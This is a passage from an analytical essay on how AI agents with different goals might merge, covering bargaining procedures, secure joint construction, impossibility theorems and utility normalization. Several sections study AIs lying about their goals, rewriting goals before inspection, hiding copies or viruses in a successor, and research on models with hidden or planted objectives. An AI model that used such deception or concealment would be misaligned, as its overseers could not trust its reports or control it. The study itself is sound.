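| Compromise | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Mostly staples | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| All staples | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If both AIs are honest, the compromise wins with a total of 14. If only the paperclip AI lies, the compromise falls to 12 and "mostly paperclips" wins with 13. The paperclip AI then gets 8 instead of 7, and the staple AI gets 5. If both lie, the two lopsided options tie at 11, and a coin flip between them gives each AI 6.5 on average. Each AI therefore gains from lying whatever the other does, but both do worse when both lie than when both are honest.

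The parties also lose control once they have handed everything over to a successor. Suppose the successor is indifferent between serving Alice and Bob, and a friend of Alice offers to sell it cheaper pies if Alice gets to eat them. The successor may then spend Bob's resources on pies for Alice, and Bob has no vote to stop it.

The parties would struggle to prevent such surprises by agreeing in advance on what the successor will do in every situation, since even 20 yes-or-no circumstances can combine in more than a million ways. Ngo thinks it is more practical to bargain over a procedure, which also works in cases nobody foresaw. In principle the parties could use the Nash bargaining solution to choose one, though he knows of little work on this. Once a party has merged, it can't correct a utility function that handles unforeseen cases badly.

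### How the procedures work

The best-known incentive-compatible procedure is "I cut, you choose", in which neither party has to believe what the other says. Alice cuts a cake into two pieces and Bob takes the one he prefers. If Alice cuts pieces she values equally, she gets half the value whichever piece Bob takes, and Bob gets at least half by his own measure.

The procedure can still waste value. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and Alice gets 80% of its value from the chocolate while Bob gets 80% from the vanilla. If Alice cuts without knowing Bob's tastes and puts half of each flavour in each piece, both get 50%, although they could have had 80% each. If she knows his tastes, she can offer him slightly more than five-eighths of the vanilla, which he will barely prefer, and keep a piece worth almost 87.5% to her. Bob then has a reason to hide his tastes. Cutting also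 requires something the parties can usefully divide. In Dai's example with the 60% thresholds, half the universe is worth nothing to either AI.

Ngo lists several other simple procedures. Each agent can take sole charge of one type of decision. For example, the paperclip AI could choose where to mine and the staple AI where to build railways. Neither can gain by lying about its goals, but the mines may end up far from the railways. The agents can also draw lots for each decision and let the winner choose the option it likes best. With the three original options, each AI expects 5 from drawing lots, compared with 7 from the compromise. Or one agent can choose which of the others will decide, but this works well only if some candidate has both the ability and suitable goals.

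If agents vote between two options, none of them can gain by voting for the one it likes less. But a vote doesn't record how much each agent cares, so two agents that gain 1 each can outvote a third that loses 10. Whoever chooses the two options also has a lot of influence over the result.

Ngo's more complete design combines a prediction market for beliefs, an auction for plans and a vote for values. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if some event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to profit by buying below 70 cents or selling above it. Trading on a false belief loses money on average, but a rich agent may accept that loss to move a price if the coalition will act on that price.

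Markets are less suitable for choosing plans. An agent can profit by predicting any part of a plan it expects to succeed, but making the plan succeed requires coordinating every part. Ngo therefore suggests an auction in which the winner gets to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns. An agent that expects its plan to earn 6 also expects to lose if it pays more than 6, so it has little reason to exaggerate the plan's value. One of his readers objected that an agent might overbid to mislead the others and profit later. A poor agent may also be unable to afford the right to carry out the best plan. And since the paperclip AI and the staple AI have no common unit of reward, they would have to bid with something both can use, such as energy.

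No later event reveals whose values were correct, so a market can't settle disagreements about them. Ngo suggests a random ballot, in which each agent names an option and one ballot, drawn at random, decides the outcome. An agent has no reason to name anything but its favourite unless doing so changes how others vote. Agents can also agree to switch to a compromise together, which would raise the expected utility of the paperclip AI and the staple AI from 5 to 7 each. But if the staple AI switches, the paperclip AI can go back to voting for all paperclips and expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, so the AIs still need to enforce their deal. Ngo adds that when agents can bargain over their votes, each has a reason to start from an extreme position and demand concessions.

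### The reply from the frontier

One of Ngo's readers objected that if a procedure leaves two AIs below the frontier, they would choose to merge instead, because some merge would make both better off. By the frontier argument, their successor would then maximize a weighted sum of their utility functions, perhaps after a coin toss to choose the weights.

Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for some decisions and they can't always talk first, some of their choices will clash. They could avoid this by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account. Few people would agree to that, because nothing would make the dictator keep considering those wishes. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for a similar reason. Ngo is asking which merged agents the parties can build using existing agents, when none of them trusts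 another with all the power. The frontier argument becomes persuasive again if two AIs can build a third that both can trust.

Another reader pointed out that a single successor agent could consult the parties and act as their coalition would want, for example by holding internal votes or auctions. It would then need to keep some version of each party running to vote or bid, so much of the coalition would survive inside it.

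### Building the successor together

In his exchange with Ngo, Dai suggested that AIs could build a trustworthy successor by a method from Tim Freeman, a participant in the early mailing-list discussions. In Freeman's version, an AI proves to another AI what source code it runs by letting a new machine replace it. Both AIs monitor this machine's construction to check that it runs the stated code. The first AI then transfers all its resources to the new machine and shuts down. If both AIs transfer their resources to the same machine, they have merged. Dai calls this secure joint construction. It relies on a new AI being easier to verify than an existing one, as Dai argued in 2008.

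Readers of an earlier post by Dai modelled secure joint construction as a game. Each party submits a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, the new machine carries out the plan. Otherwise, each party uses its fallback. A plan can be stable if each party gets at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. If each party's security level is 4, every plan worth at least 4 to both can be stable, including many lopsided ones. The method therefore enforces an agreement but doesn't help the parties choose one. Dai accepted this and said he wanted to eliminate courts but not bargaining.

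A party could also cheat during the transfer of resources. Dai would program the new machine so that if B fails to transfer its resources, the machine acts exactly as A would, and if A fails, it acts exactly as B would. It carries out the joint plan only when both transfers are complete, so neither party risks anything by going first. The machine must therefore be able to detect whether a transfer is complete.

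### Goals that nobody can read

Ngo objected that secure joint construction solves the problem only if the parties' source code contains explicit utility functions. If the paperclip AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the staple AI can watch every step of the construction and still not know whether the successor has the right goal.

Dai has given two answers to such doubts. He thinks AIs that improve themselves may eventually adopt explicit goals, because these make coordination easier and protect against manipulation and unintended changes in values. He also suggests that AIs without explicit goals could still negotiate and build a successor whose values are a compromise, somewhat as two people raise a child. But if they can only judge the successor by its behaviour, they can't be sure how it will act in situations they haven't tested.

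Ngo considers it more important that others can read an agent's goals than that the agent maximizes expected utility. Companies merge relatively easily because they come close to having one explicit goal, shareholder value. He suggests that royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because they replaced the countries' complicated interests with the simpler interests of their rulers.

A more basic doubt is whether a utility function can contain everything an agent values. *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, a 2018 blog post, discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. Many divisions are Pareto optimal, and people use their sense of fairness to settle on one. The post concludes that human values are partly a way of making decisions, not only a ranking of outcomes. A commenter replied that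 the utility function could include fairness. If the post is right, a successor that copies only a party's ranking of outcomes would lose something the party cared about.

### Changing one's goal before the merge

Even if the parties can read each other's goals, one of them could change its goal first. In Ngo's example, an agent demands more cake, saying it will be very angry without it. This starts as a lie, but the agent can rewrite itself to make it true and then pass an honest inspection.

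Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. This will usually require that the AI cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its goals. A new utility function can serve the old one because other agents respond to the change.

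In one of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one changes itself so that it would find any share below $80 intolerable, the other will probably let it have $80. If both do this, they get nothing. Suppose each must decide without seeing what the other does, and two unchanged agents would split the money evenly. The only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to change itself with probability 0.6. They then fail to agree 36% of the time, and each gets $32 on average instead of $50.

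Dai answered that the parties should look for each other's real utility functions, perhaps in each AI's training records, instead of accepting the current ones. He also thought a superintelligent AI could probably guess the other's goals well from simulations and its own historical knowledge. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent AI can put as much effort into deception as the other puts into detecting it. An AI that behaved differently when it was weaker may have sincerely changed, or may have learned to hide its goals.

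A party could also change itself so that it hates giving in to such demands. Miller and colleagues discuss this as a defence against blackmail but point out that blackmail is hard to define. An agent that insists on $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one that asks for $50 seems reasonable, and a barista who won't sell a coffee for less than $3.95 is just charging for it.

Another participant suggested that AIs might learn to reveal their internals to each other verifiably, each on condition that the other does the same. They could then reach the frontier without the losses from voting. Miller and colleagues write that AIs could protect their other secrets by submitting their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. The program would still have to detect recent goal changes, because an AI gains bargaining power from a change only if others can see it.

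Openness can also hurt an AI in a weak position. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AI can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and raids the surrounding fields. If it can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, so silence reveals a weak castle, which the attacker destroys. If losing the castle is more than twice as bad as a raid, the AI is better off being able to lie, even though everyone knows that it can.

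### What researchers can verify

Secure joint construction requires the parties to check what they are building, and researchers have made progress on this for ordinary software. *Attestable builds* (2025) describes the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers broke into a company's build server and added code to its software updates. Nobody could have found the attack by reading the source code, because it hadn't changed. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) presents a way to prove cryptographically that a program came from particular source code, and anyone can check the proof without repeating the build. The method worked for all 252 programs tested, of which 52 were source files from two cryptography libraries and 200 were randomly generated. Two AIs could use similar proofs for parts of a successor, but they couldn't learn the goals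 encoded in a neural network's parameters from the code that runs it.

Asking a model about its goals is unreliable even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a version of it with a known hidden objective 22 yes-or-no questions. The ordinary model falsely confessed on four of them, saying, for example, that it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not supposed to disclose to users. The researchers concluded that both versions were unreliable at describing themselves.

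A dishonest party could also admit to a minor goal to conceal a more important one. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which studies how to train models to report hidden objectives, tests for this by giving the model a plausible, innocent objective that it can mention if it accidentally reveals that it has a second goal. In these tests, the model's instructions state the hidden objective. A model may find it harder to report a goal that it acquired through training and has never seen in words.

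Researchers can also look for goals inside a model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted three objectives in each of two models by adding small sets of trained parameters. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert, defend Ptolemy's epicycles and advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with features shared by a panel of reference models and analysed what these features could not explain. Suppressing what they found reduced the rate at which the models expressed the planted objectives from 100% to zero. Suppression worked while the models wrote their answers, but not if applied only while they read the prompt.

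Inspecting a party to a merge would be harder than this experiment. The researchers knew which objectives they had planted and analysed answers that showed them, whereas a party could hide its goal until after the merge. They also treat the method as a diagnostic tool, because suppressing features can make a model's answers generic. None of these experiments measures how much of one outcome a model would give up for another, which the parties need to know to write down its utility function. Ngo's concern about having to rely on what agents report is therefore justified for current neural networks.

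### How long a merge would last

A complete merge leaves neither party with the means to break the deal, but one of them may have secretly kept something back.

Suppose the paperclip AI has hidden a copy of itself with some resources, and the successor is carrying out a compromise that is worth 7 to the copy. If the copy attacks and wins, it gets 10. If it loses, the successor still values paperclips and continues with the compromise, so the copy risks little beyond the damage from the fight. The parties could program the successor to stop serving any party whose copy attacks it. If p is the copy's chance of winning, it then expects 10p from attacking and 7 from waiting, so it attacks only if p is above 0.7. A small hidden reserve is unlikely to give it such good odds. However, a hidden copy of the staple AI could exploit this rule by staging an attack and blaming the paperclip AI.

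A party might also hide something in the successor. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that adopts a new goal but leaves behind a computer virus that will later restore the old goal. The AI wants to keep its new goal, so it spends resources looking for the virus. Other agents trust the AI less because they know about the danger. Joint monitoring makes it harder to hide a virus, but the parties may not notice one if they can't interpret what they have built.

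An outsider can undo a merge even if neither partner defects. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer each adopt a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so the former paperclip maximizer has now agreed to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by accepting the first change only with a rule against later changes that would be a loss by its original goal. But its partner might trust it less if its old goal still limited which goals it could adopt.

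Agents that stay separate can protect themselves against some of these dangers, but they can still break their agreement. One critic of coalitional agency argued that a coalition is unstable because its members could choose a leader at random and then act as one expected utility maximizer. Ngo replied that a randomly chosen leader would be far from the frontier, and that countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind those that don't. That competitive pressure depends on rivals, so it would not protect a coalition that already controlled everything.

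## Whether agents with different beliefs can become one coherent agent

Different beliefs can prevent a merge. In Dai's example, two AIs want to open a safe but disagree about its combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar that an attempt costs at 2, and expects 2.7 from trying its own guess. A successor with the average of their priors would try neither guess, which leaves each AI with 2. Both AIs can predict this, so, as Dai points out, both refuse to merge.

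The AIs have the same values in one sense, but the example works only if each counts just its own dollar and the winnings from its own guess. If both cared about one shared total, each would think the other was wasting a dollar. Keeping both dollars would be worth 4 to each, more than the 2.7 they expect from two attempts, so they would welcome the cautious successor.

Choosing a different prior for the successor doesn't solve the problem. A successor with a single prior pays for a guess only if it thinks the guess has more than a 2/3 chance of being right. At most one combination opens the safe, so it can't give both guesses that high a chance. It will therefore never pay for both, whatever weights it gives the AIs.

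### An impossibility theorem

The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that this kind of difficulty is general, and Philippe Mongin proved a version in 1995 for agents with subjective probabilities. An informal statement appears in Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay he had written in 1997. The theorem has these conditions:

- Each party maximizes expected utility according to its own prior.
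- The successor also maximizes expected utility, with one prior and one utility function.
- The successor respects every unanimous preference between two options.
- The parties differ in both their priors and their utility functions.

Under these conditions, the successor must copy one of the parties. The two exceptions, according to Brandl (2020) in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, are when the parties all have the same prior, which is Harsanyi's case, and when they all have the same utility function.

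The proof is easiest to understand through choices that matter to only one party. Suppose the paperclip AI thinks a new alloy has a 60% chance of lasting, and the staple AI thinks it has a 40% chance. The successor must choose between producing extra paperclips if the alloy lasts and producing them if a fair coin lands heads. The paperclip AI prefers the alloy option, and the staple AI is indifferent because the number of staples is the same either way. If the successor follows Strong Pareto, it must prefer the alloy option too, so it must give the alloy more than a 50% chance of lasting.

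If the reward is extra staples instead of extra paperclips, the staple AI prefers the coin and the paperclip AI is indifferent, so the successor must give the alloy less than a 50% chance. No single prior can meet both requirements. Even a tiny disagreement is enough, because if the AIs' probabilities were 51% and 50%, a coin with a 50.5% chance of heads would produce the same contradiction.

Strong Pareto therefore rules out every successor. Under a weaker unanimity condition, the successor can avoid the contradiction by giving one AI a weight of zero. If the successor doesn't care about staples, we can't infer anything about its prior from the second choice, so it can adopt the paperclip AI's beliefs and goals.

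### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin argued that the successor shouldn't have to respect every unanimous preference. Two parties can prefer the same option because their disagreements about the facts and about the goal cancel out, which he called spurious unanimity.

Let c and c′ be two outcomes and E an event. Plan a leads to c if E happens and to c′ otherwise, while plan b does the reverse. Party i's expected gain from choosing a instead of b is

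[Pᵢ(E) − Pᵢ(not E)] · [uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(c′)]

If party 1 thinks E is likely and prefers c, both factors are positive. If party 2 thinks E is unlikely and prefers c′, both factors are negative. The product is positive in each case, so both parties choose a.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. If each is 85% sure that he will win, he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 and prefers to fight. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so an equally weighted sum favours calling off the duel under any prior. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that the gentlemen's agreement is not a reason for society to approve of the duel. They do not conclude that society should stop it.

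Mongin argues that someone who decides for a group needs reasons, and can take them only from its members' reasons. In the duel, these reasons conflict, so the agreement supports neither option. He extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. For example, a bridge to a richer country will make life more convenient for the poor but destroy a traditional way of life. Cynics support the bridge to end the tradition and put up with the convenience, while sentimentalists support it for the convenience and put up with the loss. Mongin considers their agreement spurious.

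This extension would count against almost any merge. Both AIs prefer the compromise to a ruinous war, the paperclip AI because of the paperclips and the staple AI because of the staples, and each would rather do without what the other wants. Parties that merge to serve opposed goals can hardly accept that opposed goals make their agreement worthless. The objection is more convincing when it concerns beliefs, since two parties who disagree about the same probability can't both be right.

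### Averaging beliefs and goals separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore apply the unanimity condition only to options whose outcome probabilities all parties agree on. If all parties are indifferent between two such options, the successor must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the successor's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions and its prior is a weighted sum of their priors. The weights on the priors add up to 1, but they can differ from the weights on the utility functions. Further conditions are needed to ensure that none is negative.

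A condition about options on which the parties' beliefs agree also determines what the successor believes where the parties disagree. Suppose every party gives some event a 50% chance. All of them are then indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The successor must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a 50% chance. The proof builds on this to show that the successor's probability for any event is a linear function of the parties' probabilities for that event.

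Brandl adds conditions on how the successor's preferences change when the parties' preferences do. For groups of at least three, these conditions lead to one rule, which takes the plain average of the priors, rescales each utility function to run from 0 to 1, and adds the rescaled functions. Suppose two members of such a group are as follows and the others are indifferent to everything.

| | First member | Second member |
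|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Utility of outcome a | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of outcome b | 0 | 1 |
| Utility of outcome c | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A risky plan leads to a in state 1 and b in state 2, and a safe plan always leads to c. The first member expects a utility of 0.9 from either plan. The second expects 0.9 from the risky plan and 0.8 from the safe one. Neither member prefers the safe plan, but Brandl's rule chooses it because its utilities add up to 1.7, while the risky plan's add up to only 1.

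Each of these successors is coherent in the sense that it has one prior and one utility function. But in the safe example, averaging produces the successor that both AIs reject. The restricted condition removes the contradiction, but the parties still don't get what they want.

### What an average leaves out

Averaging also goes wrong when the parties disagree because they have seen different things. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Say 10% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew black says 90%.

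If both say 10%, any average of their opinions is 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Mongin had considered limiting the unanimity condition to cases where the parties agree about both probabilities and utilities, but this example persuaded him that the limit was not enough.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the restricted condition can force a group to contradict what all its members would prefer if they pooled their information. It adds that a planner who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool that information. An earlier version, *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022), treats how to combine goals as an ethical question and how to combine beliefs as a question about evidence, so one theorem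 need not answer both.

Pivato and Tchouante's unanimity condition applies only to sequences of choices in which everyone's probabilities approach the same values. For instance, people may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but if their beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible values, each will give close to a 50% chance that its tenth decimal digit is even. Pivato and Tchouante prove that this condition makes the successor's utility function a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions but does not determine its beliefs. Their result also covers some parties that do not maximize expected utility, such as those that consider several priors plausible.

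A merged agent that updates an averaged prior can end up with different beliefs than if the original agents had updated first and then averaged. In an example from Yang's *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), Alice gives a 90% chance to no outbreak of a disease and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Then they learn that there is an outbreak. If we average their updated opinions, mild and severe are equally likely. If we average their priors and then update, the probability of a mild outbreak is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Yang considers the 9% answer reasonable because Alice predicted badly, and proves that a rule must copy one expert if it gives the same result in either order and meets two unanimity conditions.

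Critch's formula for shifting weights, with equal starting weights, would also reduce Alice's weight to 1/11. But that successor would give less weight to both her beliefs and her goals, whereas a successor with an averaged prior gives less weight only to her beliefs.

### Bets and other deals

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for individual deals. Everyone involved must prefer the deal according to their own beliefs, and there must also be a single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all prefer it.

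In one example, Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She won't risk her own money, so Barry provides the $1 million in return for half the profit. Agnes thinks the chance of success is 90% and Barry thinks it is 30%. This deal passes because both would accept it if they agreed that the chance was 30%. The other three deals in the table depend on opposite beliefs, so they fail.

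| Deal | What would make each party prefer it | Possible under one belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Duel | Each man's chance of winning is above 5/6 | No |
| Alice and Bob's bet on the cake, instead of an even split | Red is above 2/3 for Alice, green is above 2/3 for Bob | No |
| Trying both guesses at the safe | Each guess is above 2/3 | No |
| Agnes's company | Success is above 0 for Agnes and above 1/6 for Barry | Yes |

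One can apply the test without knowing what the parties believe, since the thresholds depend only on their utilities. If the parties want a deal that fails the test, then by the theorem, a bookmaker who knows their utilities can collect a fee by designing a bet that at least two of them would accept even if they were fully insured. This result holds when each party cares only about its own wealth and doesn't enjoy risk.

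The test identifies which agreements deserve respect but doesn't rank every option, so it can't serve as the successor's goal. Two AIs could use it to screen the terms of a merger, but they would still have to decide what the successor believes.

### Parties that are unsure of their beliefs

It might help if the parties admitted that they weren't sure of their priors. Suppose the paperclip AI considers any probability from 50% to 70% plausible for the alloy, and the staple AI any from 40% to 60%. Each prefers one option to another only if the first is at least as good under every prior it considers plausible, and otherwise makes no judgement. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a successor that compares options in the same way can respect unanimity and give both parties positive weight if some prior is plausible to both. In this example, the successor's range would have to lie between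 50% and 60%.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that this solution is fragile. If the parties consider some priors more plausible than others, they must share a most plausible prior, or the successor has to ignore at least one of them. For example, if two AIs' best guesses for the probability of an event are 60% and 59%, they can't both have positive weight, even if their ranges overlap almost completely.

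Spurious unanimity can also arise when the parties have the same range of beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a reform that gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state, and the reverse in the other. The status quo gives both 0. Both find it plausible that the first state has any probability from 20% to 80%. Ann expects 10 from the reform if that probability is 80%, and Bob expects 10 if it is 20%, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform.

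If the successor had to respect this shared hesitation, it couldn't say so either, even though the reform's utilities add up to −40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that this requirement leads to a dictator over goals unless all the parties with positive weight have the same single prior. A dictator is no longer necessary when the requirement covers only choices on which the parties' tastes agree. The successor's range of priors must then include some weighted average of every combination of one plausible prior from each party, so it can't drop the beliefs it finds inconvenient. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) prove a similar result for parties that are unsure of their own goals.

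### Giving up a single belief

The shifting-weights successor responds to the theorem in the opposite way, by respecting every unanimous preference, including spurious ones, and giving up a single prior and utility function. In the safe example, it tries both guesses, judging each by the beliefs of the AI that made it, and gives each AI the 2.7 it expected from staying separate.

We can also describe this successor as having one prior, if its utility function may depend on the state of the world. In the cake example with equal weights, its score for a plan adds 0.5 · Pₐ(s) · uₐ + 0.5 · P_b(s) · u_b over the two colours s, where a stands for Alice and b for Bob. The same score is the expected value, under a prior that gives red and green 50% each, of the following utilities:

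- 0.9uₐ + 0.1u_b if the cake is red
- 0.1uₐ + 0.9u_b if the cake is green

The successor behaves as if it had no opinion about the colour but cared nine times as much about Alice when the cake was red. A prior of 80% red with different multipliers would describe the same behaviour. Its choices therefore don't reveal what it believes, which is one reason economists find state-dependent utility troublesome. According to Pivato and Tchouante, Yves Sprumont has developed group decision rules that also keep the full unanimity condition and give up ordinary expected utility.

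This successor is coherent by some standards but not others. It fails Mongin's standard because the value it assigns to an outcome changes with facts that neither party cares about. But it maximizes one fixed sum over complete plans, so no series of trades can lead it to a certain loss if it keeps to its plan.

### When each party can refuse

The case against spurious unanimity is strongest when someone decides for people who can't opt out. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler give the example of a country that has to choose one nuclear power policy for everybody. They consider averaged beliefs and goals relevant to such decisions but much less relevant to voluntary trade. Two AIs negotiating a merger have no government above them to decide whether their reasons are good enough. Either can refuse, so an averaged successor has to look better to both than staying separate.

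Each AI may still agree to merge. By its own estimate, each loses 0.7 when the successor leaves the safe shut. If merging also prevents a war in which each would lose 4, both will accept. Mongin's theorem therefore doesn't rule out AIs with different priors merging into a coherent agent, but it shows that such an agent must sometimes reject a plan that all of them prefer. The AIs have to decide whether the other benefits of merging outweigh this.

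A veto gives less protection when refusing leads to war. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary of the economist, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war when both are confident of winning. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI are each 90% sure of winning a war that would leave the winner with 8 and the loser with nothing. Each expects 7.2 from fighting and only 7 from the compromise, so both prefer war. If they could agree on a harmless test of who would have won, a shifting-weights successor could offer a bet on the result, and each AI would expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 from it. The bet would rest on opposite beliefs, as the war does, but it would destroy nothing.

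The parties might nevertheless want a rule against bets. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from betting on the cake and 20 from an even split, so a ban would seem to leave each of them 7 worse off. They would accept a ban only if they doubted their own judgement. Such doubt would be sensible, since each can see that an equally confident party disagrees.

### Whether the disagreement would last

Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem suggests that this doubt should often end the disagreement. If two agents start from the same prior and update it correctly, they must agree on the probability of an event once their opinions on it are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other does, and so on), even if they have seen different evidence.

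Mongin's urn shows how talking can produce this result. Suppose one person has drawn a white ball and the other a black one. The first says there is a 10% chance of an even number of white balls, and the second says 90%. Each can now work out what the other drew without being told, and both conclude that the chance is zero, because exactly one ball was white. Averaging their first opinions would have given 50%, a poor compromise.

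One exchange is not always enough for the parties to learn everything relevant from each other, and Mongin conjectures that no fixed number is enough in every case. Two AIs that pool their memories don't need these exchanges, since each can see the other's evidence directly.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler think people obviously keep disagreeing, and cite the amount of trade in financial markets as evidence. Such disagreement is compatible with Aumann's theorem if people start from different priors, or if they have a common prior but don't know what information others could have received. Pooling memories would deal with the second cause but not the first.

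Different priors are harder to reconcile, because no further evidence is available to explain the disagreement. But Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler consider it meaningful for people to debate probabilities and try to persuade each other, so a prior isn't simply a taste. If one of the AIs at the safe learned that its confidence in its guess came from an arbitrary choice by its designers, it might revise its prior before merging. If it saw no reason to, the AIs would have to choose between a successor that averages their beliefs and one that lets them bet.

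## How the weights would be set

Even if the paperclip AI and the staple AI agree on every probability and know each other's utility functions, they still have to choose a point on the frontier. They could put both utility functions on a common scale and give them equal weights, or they could bargain over the outcome and derive the weights from the result. The choice of method matters most when one AI could do well without a deal, because that affects the weights only if they bargain.

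### A common scale

Range normalization puts the parties' scores on a common scale by assigning 0 to each party's worst option and 1 to its best, as Brandl's rule does. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, the economist Kenneth Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951. With the three original options, normalization only divides every score by ten, so the compromise still wins.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord object that range normalization considers only the two endpoints. They focus on a person torn between moral theories, but think their arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that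 absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family from a murderer by lying. Under range normalization, lying is as bad according to the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are according to the first, so she should tell the truth.

They tentatively prefer variance normalization, which gives every utility function the same variance (the average squared distance from its mean). Suppose one party assigns a utility of 1 to half of all options and 0 to the rest, while another assigns 0.5 to 98% of options, 1 to the best 1% and 0 to the worst 1%. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07, so variance normalization stretches the second party's scale about seven times as much as the first's. The second party then has more influence over ordinary decisions, where little is at stake for it.

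A variance is an average over options, so the parties must also agree on how likely the successor is to face each option. They should set the scales once, for all the successor's decisions. If the successor set new scales for each decision, it could choose A over B, B over C and C over A. It would also have to treat every decision as equally important to both parties.

Both methods can reward exaggeration. Under range normalization, a party often does best by giving a utility of 1 to every option above some threshold and 0 to every option below it or, if it can't lie, by changing its goals to match.

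Variance normalization penalizes exaggeration. Suppose the three original options are equally likely and the paperclip AI claims that the compromise is worth 0 to it. The standard deviation of its reported utilities rises from 4.19 to 4.71, so its score for all paperclips falls from 2.39 to 2.12. The staple AI's honest score for all staples is still 2.39, so all staples wins and the paperclip AI gets nothing. But the penalty is not always large enough to make lying backfire. In the earlier example with five options, the paperclip AI could gain by understating the value of the compromise, and the same lie still works under variance normalization because "mostly paperclips" scores 3.73 and the compromise 3.47.

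One argument for variance normalization is that it removes the incentive to exaggerate if all voters agree on how likely each outcome is. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn considers this assumption very unrealistic and thinks the strategic voting that variance normalization leads to in practice is especially harmful. Two AIs that can predict each other's reports, as in the five-option case, can't rely on this assumption either.

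A common scale also gives a strong party no reason to join. If the paperclip AI could get 8 without a deal, it would refuse a successor with equal weights, because that successor would choose the compromise and give the paperclip AI only 7. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues against choosing weights by normalization even for distant agents that can't negotiate. He favours the Nash bargaining solution because such agents might settle on it independently.

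### Two bargaining solutions

In bargaining theory, as Kibris (2008) explains, a rule takes the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point and selects one feasible combination of payoffs. Nash proposed four conditions for such a rule:

- The result is Pareto optimal.
- Changing the zero or unit of a party's utility function doesn't change the chosen outcome.
- If the parties' positions are symmetric, they get equal payoffs.
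- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result.

Only one rule meets all four. If d₁ and d₂ are the parties' utilities at the disagreement point, it selects the point that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

The fourth condition is the most controversial, because an option can give an agent leverage even if it isn't chosen. For example, the staple AI might offer to give up all staples if the paperclip AI gives up all paperclips. Under Nash's rule, losing the ability to make this offer would not worsen the staple AI's outcome.

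Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced this condition in 1975. They required that if the options improve for one party while the other's best possible result stays the same, the first party doesn't end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and a new factory design makes (10, 6.5) possible. The Nash solution moves from the compromise to the new option, so the staple AI's utility falls from 7 to 6.5 even though the AIs have only gained options.

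In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

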